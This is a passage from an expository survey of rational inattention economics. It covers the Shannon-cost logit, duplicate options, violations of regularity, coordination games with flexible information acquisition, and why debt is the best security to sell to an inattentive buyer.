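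The other axiom concerns two actions that lead to the same consequence. The ratio of their probabilities must not depend on what that consequence is, or on what the remaining actions offer. Actions 1 and 2 both lead to a mug in state 1 and a pen in state 2, so P_1(ω)/P_2(ω) must be the same in both states.

Luce's condition would also require actions 1 and 2 to be equally likely in state 2, because both lead to a pen. Matějka and McKay let the probabilities differ, because the decision maker may have had a better opinion of one action beforehand. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values of e^(u/λ) are 4 for a mug, 3 for a T-shirt, 2 for a pen and 1 for nothing. In state 2 the formula gives probabilities of 0.455, 0.273 and 0.273. Action 1 is 1.67 times as likely as action 2, and the same ratio holds in state 1, where both lead to a mug.

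Matějka and McKay prove that, if the decision maker takes at least three actions with positive probability, the two axioms hold exactly when the weighted logit formula reproduces the choices for some weights and payoffs. The analyst does not need to know the payoffs or the prior. In states where two actions have the same consequence, the ratio of their choice probabilities equals the ratio of their weights. The analyst can then find the payoffs by varying one action's consequence while holding another's fixed, and recording how the log of the ratio of their choice probabilities changes. The axioms do not restrict the weights, so they test the form of the formula but not whether the decision maker has chosen the weights optimally.

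### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Economists usually present Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom as a story about buses. A traveller who is indifferent between a red bus and a train takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller does not care about. Luce's axiom keeps the red bus and the train equally likely, and the two buses are equally good, so each option gets a probability of one third. Adding the blue bus therefore cuts the train's probability from a half to a third, though it would make more sense for the train to keep its half and the buses to split the rest.

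In the Shannon model, the train does keep its half. Matějka and McKay call two actions *duplicates* if the decision maker knows beforehand that they have the same payoff in every state, even without knowing what that payoff is. Suppose that actions N and N + 1 are duplicates. Then e^(u_N(ω)/λ) and e^(u_(N+1)(ω)/λ) are equal in every state, and the reduced objective becomes

Σ_ω μ(ω) λ ln [ Σ_{j<N} P_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ) + (P_N + P_(N+1)) e^(u_N(ω)/λ) ].

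When action N is duplicated, the weights on N and its copy appear only as a sum. Choosing this sum is the same problem as choosing the weight on N without the copy, so the best sum equals N's original weight and the other weights do not change. The denominator of the logit formula is also unchanged, so in every state N and its copy together have the probability that N had alone.

Under rational inattention, choice probabilities also depend on what the decision maker believes in advance. Suppose an employer with λ = 0.5 thinks two applicants are equally likely to be the suitable one. The employer hires the right one with probability 0.881. If a third applicant applies who is interchangeable with the other two, the probability of hiring the first applicant when only that applicant is suitable falls to 0.787. If the third application is instead a duplicate of the second applicant's form, the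 probability stays at 0.881. The payoffs in that state are 1, 0 and 0 in both cases, so an ordinary logit based on them would give 0.787 both times.

Matějka and McKay also study actions that are similar without being duplicates. They move probability from states in which one of two actions pays well and the other badly to states in which both pay well or both pay badly. Each action's chance of paying well stays the same, but the chance that at least one of them pays well falls, and the decision maker chooses one of the two less often.

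Their example again has two buses and a train. The train pays 0.5 for certain. A bus pays 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and each bus is fast with probability one half. The two speeds have correlation ρ. The train is the best choice only when both buses are slow, which happens with probability (1 + ρ)/4. All three options have an expected payoff of 0.5, whatever the correlation. The table gives the solution for λ = 0.4.

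| Correlation of the buses' speeds | Chance that the train is best | Probability of taking the train | Probability of taking each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.324 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.425 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the top row the buses are duplicates, and the traveller treats them as one option. As the correlation falls, one bus is more likely to be fast when the other is slow. The traveller then pays more attention to which bus is faster and less to whether either beats the train.

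The inequality for untaken actions shows when the traveller stops taking the train. With a weight of one half on each bus, it becomes

c(1 + ρ)/4 + (1 − ρ)/c ≤ 1, where c = e^(1/(2λ)) + e^(−1/(2λ)).

When λ is 0.4, c is about 3.78 and the inequality holds for any correlation below about −0.31. At a correlation of about −0.31, both buses are still slow 17 per cent of the time, but the traveller never takes the train because finding out that both are slow would take more attention than it is worth.

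### When an action improves

In an ordinary logit, raising an option's payoff makes that option more likely and all the others less likely. Similarly, Matějka and McKay state that in the Shannon model, an action's unconditional probability never falls if its payoff rises in some states and falls in none.

With two actions, it is easy to prove that improving action 1 in some state raises the best weight p on it, when the decision maker sometimes takes each action. Let x(ω) = e^(Δu(ω)/λ) − 1, where Δu(ω) is the gain from action 1 over action 0. The best p makes the average of x/(1 + px) over the prior equal to zero. This ratio rises with x and falls with p. Improving action 1 in a state raises x there, so p must rise to bring the average back to zero.

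With three or more actions the result can fail. The proof in Matějka and McKay's supplementary material (2014) establishes that the improvement makes it worthwhile to raise the action's weight if the other weights stay where they are. But the other weights also adjust. Consider this problem, with λ at 0.5:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
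| Payoff of action 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Payoff of action 2 | 0 | −2 | 1.25 |
| Payoff of action 3 | −2 | 0 | 1.15 |

The optimal weights are 0.818, 0.166 and 0.016. If the payoff of action 1 in state 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.4, they become 0.804, 0.074 and 0.123, so the decision maker takes action 1 slightly less often. Actions 2 and 3 are both useful in state 3, but taking action 2 by mistake loses little only in state 1, and taking action 3 by mistake loses little only in state 2. The higher payoff increases the loss from mistakes in state 1, so the decision maker replaces much of action 2 with action 3. The probability of action 1 rises from 0.900 to 0.959 in state 1 but falls from 0.987 to 0.922 in state 2, which is more likely than state 1. The argument about similar actions ignores this kind of adjustment, so it is most reliable in symmetric cases such as the two buses.

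A weaker result holds for any number of actions. Improving an action in one state never lowers its probability in that state. If the payoff of action 1 in state ω rises by d, the value of each plan rises by μ(ω) d P_1(ω). The old plan was at least as good as any other, and a plan with a lower P_1(ω) gains less, so that plan is now worse than the old one. By the same reasoning, raising the payoff of action 1 by the same amount in every state never lowers its unconditional probability.

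In the example, improving action 1 also made action 3 much more likely. In a standard random utility model, improving one option can never make another more likely. Csaba (2018), in *Attentional Complements*, studies cases in which improving one good leads people to choose another more often, although the two are substitutes in their payoffs. Suppose a city gives its buses an exclusive lane. A traveller who used to check the traffic before choosing between the bus and the train no longer needs to. The traveller may spend the time looking at air fares instead, and so find cheap flights more often and fly more.

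Matějka and McKay contrast their monotonicity result with a case in which the decision maker does not choose the signal. Two states are equally likely. Action 1 pays −2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while action 2 pays 0 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The decision maker observes the payoff of action 2 plus a random error between −1 and 1. The two possible payoffs are far enough apart for this signal to reveal the state, so the decision maker takes action 2 only in state 1, which occurs half the time. If action 2 improves to pay 0 in both states, the signal no longer reveals anything about the state. The decision maker then always takes action 1, which pays 1 on average, so the improvement lowers the probability of action 2 from one half to zero.

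Improving action 2 makes it less likely to be chosen here because the signal measures a payoff, so changing the payoff also changes what the decision maker can learn. If the probability of each signal in each state had stayed the same, action 2 would have looked at least as good after every signal as it did before the improvement, and its probability could not have fallen. In the Shannon model, where the decision maker can choose the signal, the improvement raises the probability of action 2 from 0.235 to 0.287 when λ = 2.

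### When a new action makes an old one more likely

*Regularity* is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. Matějka and McKay show that the Shannon model can violate it. Let λ be 0.5 and consider these three actions:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Payoff of action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff of action 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
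| Payoff of action 3 | 2 | −2 |

Suppose first that only actions 1 and 2 are available. Always taking action 2 yields 0.5. Full information would raise the expected payoff to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, but its information cost would be 0.281. Partial information is not worth acquiring either, because the sum in the inequality for untaken actions is 0.75 e^(−1) + 0.25 e, or about 0.955, which is below 1. The decision maker therefore always takes action 2.

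Adding action 3, which is the best action in state 1 but very bad in state 2, raises the maximum value of information from 0.125 to 0.75. Always taking action 3 would yield an expected payoff of 1, while full information would yield 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. The invariant likelihood ratio condition for actions 1 and 3 implies that the posterior probability of state 1 is 0.018 when the decision maker takes action 1 and 0.998 when the decision maker takes action 3. Bayes plausibility then determines how often the decision maker takes each action.

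| Available actions | P_1 | P_2 | P_3 | Mutual information (nats) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.747 | 0.527 | 1.472 |

The decision maker investigates to avoid action 3 in state 2. On finding that state 2 is likely, the decision maker can then use this information to take action 1, the best action in that state. The probability of action 1 rises from zero to 0.006 in state 1 and to 0.993 in state 2. Action 2 was valuable only as a safe choice for someone who knew little, so the decision maker stops taking it. The sum for action 2 is now 0.41, which is below 1.

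No random utility model can produce this pattern, because adding action 3 to such a model never makes action 1 more likely to be chosen. Whenever action 1 has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than action 2, so it would have been chosen without action 3 as well. This holds for any distribution of utilities, even if the draws for different options are correlated. Fosgerau and colleagues match rational inattention with random utility for a given prior, but Csaba notes that this equivalence requires a fixed list of options.

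Random utility cannot explain why adding an option would make an existing one more popular, even if people have different preferences. If each person has a fixed ranking, a new option can only draw people away from the old ones. Pooled data can still be misleading in other ways. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two people whose choices are random. One chooses x over y with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7. When z becomes available, their probabilities of choosing x rise to 0.3 and 0.8. On average, x is chosen 45% of the time before z is added and 55% afterward, so it goes from less popular than y to more popular, even though neither person changes which of the two they choose more often.

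Other models also allow violations of regularity, so a violation alone is not evidence of rational inattention. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), the available options affect which ones a person notices, so a new option can draw attention to an old one. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) models people dividing money with someone else, and adding the option to give everything away can make an equal split more likely. The Shannon model predicts more specifically that the old action becomes more likely mainly in the states where it is the best choice, because the new action has made information worth acquiring. Economists have tested this prediction in the laboratory.

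### Forecasting with an ordinary logit

An analyst who had seen choices only between actions 1 and 2 would have no reason to expect anyone to take action 1. A logit model fitted to these data would give action 1 a probability of zero, even after the analyst added action 3. The forecast would miss a quarter of all choices. Recording the state each time would not help, because a decision maker who learns nothing makes the same choice in every state.

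The standard logit also fails in less extreme cases. Suppose the employer with a prior of 0.6 gets a third applicant worth 0.72 in either state. Under a logit with fixed constants, the first two applicants would lose the same proportion of their probability in each state. In the Shannon model, the employer stops hiring the second applicant and hires the first 60 per cent less often. A firm that used the logit to predict which rival would lose most from its new product could pick the wrong one.

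Forecasts about existing options also depend on whether people know about a change in advance. Suppose the first applicant becomes worth 0.1 more in both states and the employer knows this. An analyst who had estimated the logit from how choices vary between states would keep the constants fixed and expect the probability of hiring that applicant to rise from 0.631 to 0.652. It actually rises to 0.669, an increase almost twice as large as forecast, because the employer also changes what to investigate. Csaba estimates a rational inattention model on travel choice data and finds that models without attention costs underestimate elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds.

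Zhu (2026), in *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, simulated 2,769 travellers choosing between car, train and plane, with characteristics taken from real trips between Montreal and Toronto. The simulated travellers knew the usual journey times, but learning about delays took effort. A rational inattention model and a logit that assumed travellers knew the delays fitted the simulated choices about equally well.

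| | True value | Rational inattention | Logit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a delay to the train or plane on its own payoff | −4.44 | −4.36 | −2.16 |
| Change in the train's share if its in-vehicle time falls by 40% (percentage points) | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

In Zhu's simulation, the standard logit estimates travellers' dislike of delays at roughly half its true value. Travellers who have not learned of a delay cannot respond to it, but the logit assumes full information, so it attributes their weak response to a weak preference. The logit also assumes that a faster train leaves each traveller's odds of choosing the car over the plane unchanged, but these odds shift in the simulation. The comparison favours the rational inattention model, because Zhu generated the choices from it and gave the estimator the true λ and prior. Even so, the logit estimated slightly more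 accurately how much of the train's gain came from each of the other modes.

The two models' forecasts can differ widely on real data, where the true values are unknown. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (Zhu, 2026) fits both models to 234 weeks of sales of 20 canned tuna products. In both, a 1 per cent price rise reduces a product's own sales by about half a per cent on average. But under the logit, the other tuna products always gain sales from the price rise, while under rational inattention they lose sales in 98 per cent of cases. This may be because a higher price on one product makes the tuna shelf less worth studying, so some shoppers buy none of the 20 products. A shop that relied on the logit would expect its other brands to recover part of the lost sales. The tuna results depend on the values of λ and the prior that Zhu assumed, and the estimates for individual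 pairs of products are unstable.

A rational inattention model does not automatically avoid these errors. Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, point out that earlier applied models assumed special prior beliefs that reduce the weighted formula to an ordinary logit. Those models are easy to estimate, but they have the logit's constant ratios and give every option a positive probability, so they cannot produce consideration sets. Turlo and colleagues instead allow any prior over a finite list of states, so they must solve for the weights numerically.

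## Coordination games in which players choose what to learn

In the problems so far, an action's payoff depends only on the state, but in a game it also depends on what other players do, and they act on what they have chosen to learn. *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (Yang, 2015) studies such a game under the entropy cost. Yang found that easily acquired information can make efficient coordination possible but also creates many equilibria, whereas earlier models had implied that it leads players to a single, inefficient outcome.

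### The investment game

Two players decide at the same time whether to invest in a project. The state θ is a number that measures how good the project is, and r > 0 is the loss from investing alone. Each player's payoffs are:

| | Other player invests | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − r |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

If both players knew θ, each would invest whenever it was above r and stay out whenever it was below 0, whatever they expected the other to do. When θ is between 0 and r, each wants to do what the other does, so "both invest" and "neither invests" are both equilibria. For any θ above 0, both players are better off if they both invest.

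In Yang's game the players do not know θ. Each privately chooses an information structure at a cost of λ per nat, and the players' signals are independent conditional on θ. Since there are two actions, each player needs only a signal that recommends investing or not. A player's strategy is therefore a function m(θ), the probability of investing in each state, whose average over the prior is p.

Suppose the other player follows the curve m_j(θ). Investing then gains player i an average of θ − r(1 − m_j(θ)) in state θ, and the logit formula applies to this gain as it would to any other. Write logit x for the log odds ln[x/(1 − x)]. The formula becomes

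θ − r(1 − m_j(θ)) = λ [logit m_i(θ) − logit p_i].

Yang proves that both players must use the same curve. To see why, suppose player 1 invested more often on average. Subtracting player 2's condition from player 1's gives

λ [logit m_1(θ) − logit m_2(θ)] + r [m_1(θ) − m_2(θ)] = λ [logit p_1 − logit p_2].

The right side is positive, so m_1 is above m_2 in every state. The log odds of m_1 and m_2 must then differ by less than those of p_1 and p_2, which means that player 1's odds in every state are less than K times player 2's, where K is the ratio of the odds of p_1 to the odds of p_2. Multiplying odds by a number above one is a concave operation on probabilities, so player 1's average probability must be below the probability whose odds are K times those of p_2. But that probability is p_1, which is a contradiction.

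An equilibrium is therefore a single curve that satisfies

**θ − r(1 − m(θ)) = λ [logit m(θ) − logit p]**

in every state and whose average is p. Yang assumes that the prior is spread widely enough to rule out equilibria in which nobody learns anything. In the examples below, r is 1 and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which meets this requirement for any λ below 1.

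### Where the players direct their attention

As in a decision made alone, the slope of the curve measures attention. Differentiating the equilibrium condition gives

m′(θ) = m(1 − m) / [λ − r m(1 − m)].

The slope is again close to zero when m is close to 0 or 1, and greatest when m is one half, where the decision is most uncertain.

The other player's attention makes the curve steeper. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the other player ignores θ and invests half the time. The best response has a slope of 0.5 at θ = 0.5, and the probability of investing rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as θ goes from −0.60 to 1.60. If both players pay attention, there is an equilibrium with p = 0.5 in which the slope at that point is 1 and the probability makes the same rise as θ goes from −0.20 to 1.20. A higher θ now makes investing more attractive both directly and because the other player is more likely to invest, so each player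 has a reason to pay attention to the same states as the other.

### The threshold at r = 4λ

At m = 1/2 the slope is 1/(4λ − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 4λ because the players respond to each other. If one player raises the probability of investing in some state by a small amount, the other's gain from investing there rises by r times that amount. Raising one's own probability by the same amount raises its marginal cost by λ/(m(1 − m)) times the amount, and this factor is at least 4λ. Each player's response to a change is therefore smaller than the change itself when r is less than 4λ, but it can be larger for probabilities around one half when r is more than 4λ. In that case, the players can sustain very different probabilities in the same state.

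For example, let λ be 0.1, so that r is 2.5 times 4λ, and let p be one half. For every θ between about 0.32 and 0.68, three values of m satisfy the condition. At θ = 0.5 they are 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. Apart from the requirement that the curve average to p, the condition applies to each state separately, so the players can use the high value in some of these states and the low value in others. In one equilibrium, both players are very likely to invest when θ is above 0.5. In another, they are very likely to invest when θ is between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.6, but very unlikely to when it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

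The value of p only shifts the curve sideways. Yang shows that every shape that solves the condition becomes an equilibrium at some position, so there are infinitely many equilibria whenever r is above 4λ. Many of them are odd, like the one in which the players stay out of a better project and invest in a worse one. But even if we consider only curves that never fall as θ rises, the point at which the players switch to investing can lie anywhere in a range:

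| λ | Lowest switching point | Highest switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

As λ approaches zero, the range approaches the whole interval from 0 to r, where both outcomes are equilibria when θ is known. Public information about θ does not remove the multiplicity, because it changes the prior, which shifts each curve without changing its shape.

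This multiplicity requires the players to be uncertain about the same thing. Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, applies the entropy cost to US airlines deciding whether to enter a market, and estimates that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information than other airlines. Each airline is uncertain about a random part of its own profit, which is independent of its rival's. The rival's decision therefore does not vary with what the airline is learning about, so the two airlines cannot switch decisions at a common point.

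### When players can buy only precision

Yang's result conflicts with the theory of *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In a global game, each player observes θ plus a small random error. Suppose each player invests when their own signal is above a cutoff c. A player whose signal is exactly c estimates θ at about c and thinks the other player's signal is as likely to be above c as below it. The expected gain from investing is then c − r/2. A player at the cutoff must be indifferent, so c = r/2. Eliminating dominated strategies one after another shows that no other strategy survives when the errors are small.

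Now suppose players can choose only how precise their information is, meaning how small the error is. As the cost of precision falls, they choose more of it, and every equilibrium approaches the same cutoff, r/2. A low information cost therefore leads to a single equilibrium here and to infinitely many in Yang's game. The error has the same distribution at every value of θ, so players must attend equally to all values and can coordinate only on how much to learn, not on which states to learn about.

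The global game's single equilibrium is inefficient because both players stay out when θ is between 0 and r/2. In the example, each player's expected payoff before information costs is 0.649 with a cutoff of 0.5 and would be 0.698 with a cutoff of 0. Yang's players can reach the better outcome when λ is close to zero. They can also do worse than in the global game, since a cutoff of 1 is also an equilibrium and yields 0.506.

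### Information that players are better off without

In a global game, players with very precise signals cannot keep to a cutoff of zero. A player whose signal is barely positive thinks there is an even chance that the other's is negative. Investing then has an expected payoff of about −r/2, so this player stays out. The other player anticipates this and stays out at slightly higher signals too, and the same reasoning repeats until the cutoff reaches r/2.

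Yang points out that the players could escape this if a third party saw their signals and told each of them only whether the signal was positive. After a report of "positive", θ averages about 1.01 in the example, and the other player has almost certainly received the same report, so both invest. They are better off because neither can find out that θ is only just above zero. A single decision maker cannot gain from having less information, because they can always ignore what is free, but in a game other players respond to what someone knows.

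With flexible learning, the players need no third party. If the other player invests whenever θ is above zero, a player only needs to learn whether θ is above zero. Learning how far above zero it is would raise the information cost without changing the decision. Neither player therefore learns this, and each can rely on the other not to.

Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, find a related problem when players can buy only ordinary noisy signals, one at a time. Each of many players can take a risky action that pays H > 0 if it succeeds and L < 0 if it fails. The action succeeds if the state is favourable enough or enough others take it. Players receive a free first signal and can pay for more. Liao and Szkup prove that the state at which the action begins to succeed does not depend on the cost, precision or number of the extra signals.

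With a single signal and a flat prior, the players' estimates of the chance of success in the borderline state are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with an estimate above −L/(H − L) act, and their share is the same however precise the signals are. This result depends on the flat prior and holds only approximately when the prior is very spread out but not flat.

When players decide for themselves whether to buy information, too many optimists and too few pessimists buy it. A planner who controlled the purchase of signals could do better by having players buy another signal only if they would otherwise refuse to act. With enough signals, coordination failure would disappear. This policy is hard to carry out, though, because it requires knowing what each player privately believes.

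### Making nearby states hard to distinguish

Yang at first attributed the many equilibria to flexibility in general, but his later work with Stephen Morris traced them to a narrower feature of entropy. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2022) lets players choose any curve m(θ) but considers many different information costs. If curves with jumps are infinitely costly, the equilibrium is unique in the limit as the cost of information is scaled down toward zero.

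Entropy depends on the probabilities of the states but not on how far apart the states are. A test that separates θ = 0.499 from θ = 0.501 has the same information cost as one that separates −1 from 2, if the probabilities are the same. Suppose the other player switches sharply from staying out to investing at θ = 0.5. A player can respond by switching sharply at the same point, or by letting the probability of investing rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 across a narrow band around 0.5. Within the band, the gradual rule leads to the wrong action a quarter of the time, and each mistake loses about 0.5, for an average loss of 0.125. It also saves an average of 0.5 nats, worth 0.05 when λ is 0.1. The loss is 2.5 times the saving, and narrowing the band does not help because both shrink in proportion to its width.

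Morris and Yang illustrate the alternative with a cost that sums, over all pairs of states, how differently the player behaves in the two states, weighted by the distance between them raised to the power −α. When α is zero, distance does not matter and there are many equilibria, as with entropy. When α is 2 or more, any jump has infinite cost. For values in between, a jump can have a finite cost but still never be worthwhile. For one version of the cost with α = 1.5, replacing a jump with a gradual rise over a narrow band of states saves an amount proportional to the square root of the band's width, while the lost payoff is proportional to the width. However small λ is, the saving exceeds the loss if the band is narrow enough, so players always choose continuous curves.

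Continuity matters because of what happens when a player shifts the whole curve slightly to the left. Morris and Yang have a continuum of players, so that m(θ) is also the share who invest. The shift makes the player invest in a few more cases, nearly all of them close to the switching point ψ. If everyone's curve is steep but continuous, the share of others investing passes through every level from 0 to 1 in this region, and each level has equal weight in the extra cases. The average gain in these cases is therefore

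∫₀¹ [ψ − r(1 − l)] dl = ψ − r/2,

where l is the share of others who invest. In equilibrium no small shift can be profitable, and when λ is close to zero the effect of a shift on the information cost is negligible (Morris and Yang assume that this effect is at most proportional to the shift). So ψ must be r/2, as in a global game. If the curves jump instead, the share investing is almost 0 on one side of ψ and almost 1 on the other. Intermediate shares never occur, and any ψ between 0 and r can be an equilibrium.

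An earlier working paper, Morris and Yang (2016), in *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, has an example that can be solved exactly. Investing costs t, between 0 and 1, and returns 1 if the share of players who invest is at least 1 − θ. The information cost depends only on the steepest slope k of a player's curve and is λ(1 − k^(−γ)), or zero if that is negative. Even a jump costs only λ. Suppose all players expect the project to succeed when θ is above ψ. If they respond with curves of slope k, it actually succeeds when θ is above

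(kψ + t) / (1 + k),

which is closer to t than ψ was. Only ψ = t reproduces itself, so if k is finite there is one equilibrium. If k is infinite, the formula returns ψ and every value between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. When λ is small, players choose a finite slope if γ is below 1 and a jump if γ is 1 or more. A small change in γ can therefore replace a single equilibrium with a continuum, even though players can make perfect distinctions at a low cost in both cases.

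When someone decides alone, a steep curve and a jump lead to nearly the same choices and payoffs, so it may matter little which one the cost favours. Morris and Yang warn that in games, assuming an entropy cost can determine the main conclusion. The experiment in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab* (Goryunov and Rigos, 2022) supports part of this account. When the visual display led participants to use continuous strategies, their average behaviour was consistent with the unique equilibrium the theory predicts.

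### Learning what the other player knows

Denti (2023), in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, keeps the entropy cost, which does not depend on how far apart the values of θ are. In Yang's game, this cost is based on the mutual information between a player's own signal and θ, whereas Denti bases it on the mutual information between a player's own signal and the pair consisting of θ and the other player's signal. Players can therefore learn about each other's information as well as about the project.

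The effect is easiest to see when each player can learn about the other's action directly. The logit formula now gives the probability of investing for each combination of θ and the other player's action:

logit Pr(invest | θ, other invests) = logit p + θ/λ,

logit Pr(invest | θ, other does not) = logit p + (θ − r)/λ.

Neither expression jumps as θ changes. In Yang's game, a jump in one player's curve makes the other's expected gain jump at the same θ, which justifies a second jump. Here the other player's behaviour enters through the action itself, so θ has only its own smooth effect. Combining the two expressions gives the odds that both players invest rather than neither:

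Pr(both invest) / Pr(neither invests) = [p/(1 − p)]² e^((2θ − r)/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the exponential outweighs the first factor, as long as investing is best in some states and staying out is best in others, whatever the other player does. Both players then invest when θ is above r/2 and stay out when it is below, which is again the outcome of the global game. The table gives the probabilities for r = 1, λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5.

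| θ | Both invest | Neither invests | Only one invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.980 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.877 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 0.877 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Even at θ = 0.5, where the players are as likely to invest as not, they almost always choose the same action. Denti explains the direction of the effect by comparing two mistakes. At θ = 0.7, a player who stays out while the other invests loses 0.7, and one who invests alone loses 0.3. Players put more effort into avoiding the first mistake, which pushes both towards investing. Game theorists call investing the *risk-dominant* action here, because it is the better response to an opponent who is equally likely to invest or stay out.

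Denti proves a similar formula for all *potential games*, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change action. With one player, the formula reduces to that of Matějka and McKay. As information becomes easy to acquire, the players coordinate on the actions that maximise this function.

Games that are not potential games may have no equilibrium. In Denti's example, the state is equally likely to be high or low, player 1 wants to match the state, and player 2 wants to match player 1. Player 1 has no reason to learn more about player 2 than the state reveals, and player 2 has no reason to learn more about the state than player 1's action reveals. Both conditions can hold only if player 2's action is unrelated to the state and to player 1's action. But when information is easy to acquire, player 2 would learn something about player 1, so no equilibrium exists.

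Whether players select the risk-dominant action also depends on the information cost. For a wider family of costs that includes mutual information, Denti shows only that players are at least as likely to coordinate on an action when it is risk-dominant as on average. Hoshino (2018) constructed costs that support any choice among the equilibria, though Denti considers those costs somewhat arbitrary.

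## Contracts, prices and messages aimed at an inattentive decision maker

In Yang's investment game, the players choose what to learn but take the payoffs as given. A seller, lender or advertiser can often set the payoffs or supply the information, knowing that the other party will then decide what to find out.

### The highest price for an unexamined security

Yang (2011), in *Optimality of Securitized Debt with Endogenous and Flexible Information Acquisition*, studies a seller who owns an asset that will pay an uncertain amount θ next year but would rather have money now. The seller designs a *security*, a promise to pay s(θ) out of the asset, and offers it at a price q. The payment must be between 0 and θ. Neither side knows θ at first, but the buyer can investigate at a cost of λ per nat of information before accepting or refusing.

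Accepting gains the buyer s(θ) − q. By Yang's condition for two actions, the buyer accepts without investigating if the average of e^(−(s−q)/λ) is at most 1. Since q is the same in every state, the factor e^(q/λ) comes outside the average, and the highest price that satisfies the condition is

**q = −λ ln E e^(−s/λ).**

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the security pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of e^(−2s) is then (1 + 0.135)/2, or 0.568, and the highest price is about 0.283. A security that pays 0.5 for certain sells for 0.5.

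The buyer is risk-neutral, and both securities pay 0.5 on average. The risky one sells for less because the buyer can gain by finding out what it will pay. At a price of 0.5, the buyer would investigate, then accept with probability 0.731 if the security will pay 1 and 0.269 if it will pay 0. The seller would sell half the time, and would receive 0.5 for a security worth 0.731 on average when it sells. Yang describes the lower price as a bribe to the buyer not to acquire information.

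The formula is the certainty equivalent of a gamble under exponential utility, with 1/λ in place of risk aversion. For small variations in s, the discount is roughly the variance of s divided by 2λ. A flat payment is not discounted because it has no variance.

### Why the best security is debt

The seller cannot promise a flat payment in every state, because the asset may pay too little to cover it. Suppose the seller values a payment of 1 next year at δ < 1 today, while the buyer values it at 1. A security that sells unexamined gains the seller q − δE[s]. Raising the payment slightly in one state increases the price at the rate e^((q−s(θ))/λ), per unit of that state's probability, and costs the seller δ. The seller should therefore raise s(θ) until the two are equal, or until the asset has nothing more to pay. They are equal at

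D = q + λ ln(1/δ),

which does not depend on θ. The best security pays θ when θ is below D and pays D otherwise. This is a debt with face value D.

For example, suppose θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. The table compares the best debt with two ways of selling shares in the asset.

| Security | Average payment | Highest unexamined price | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
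| The whole asset | 0.500 | 0.419 | 0.019 |
| 61% of whatever the asset pays (the best fixed share) | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.030 |
| Debt with face value 0.429 | 0.337 | 0.317 | 0.048 |

If information is very expensive or the seller very impatient, D exceeds anything the asset could pay, and the seller sells the asset whole.

The seller may instead prefer a price at which the buyer investigates. With λ at 0.05, the best debt that the buyer accepts without investigating has a face value of only 0.105 and earns the seller 0.014. A debt with face value 0.4 at a price of 0.36 earns the seller 0.019, even though the buyer investigates and accepts it only 41 per cent of the time.

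Yang proves that the best security is still a debt in this case. Write m for the probability that the buyer accepts in a given state. Where the payment is strictly between 0 and θ, the seller's first-order condition is

λδ = (1 − m)(q − δs + w),

where w is the same in every state. A higher s makes the last bracket smaller, so the condition then requires a lower m. But by the logit formula the buyer accepts more often when s is higher. Only one value of s can satisfy both, so the payment is flat wherever the asset can cover it. Yang also shows that the payment is never zero when the asset pays something.

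The result does not depend on the distribution of θ. A seller who owns several assets does best by pooling them and issuing one debt against the total, however the assets' payments are related. Debt also remains optimal if the buyer designs the security and the seller investigates, but the discount becomes a premium. Ignoring impatience, a seller who could investigate would sell the security that pays 0 or 1 without investigating only if the price were at least 0.717.

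Yang built on work by Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström, whose buyer can either pay a fixed fee to learn θ exactly or learn nothing. This buyer gains from learning only by avoiding purchases that pay less than the price. How the payment varies above the price makes no difference, so many securities do as well as debt. Yang's buyer can also study that variation, and making the payment flat there raises the price the seller can charge, so debt is the only optimal security.

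*Ignorance Debt and Financial Crises* (Gorton and Holmström, 2020) applies the older argument to financial crises. Bad public news about the assets behind a debt can make the debt worth investigating. To prevent investigation, people trade less than the debt's expected value, which amplifies the shock. Yang's formula gives a similar effect. With λ at 0.5, a debt certain to pay 0.5 sells for 0.5. If news then reveals a 10 per cent chance that it pays nothing, its expected payment falls to 0.45, but the highest price a buyer will pay without examining it falls further, to 0.421.

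### When the investor's information is useful

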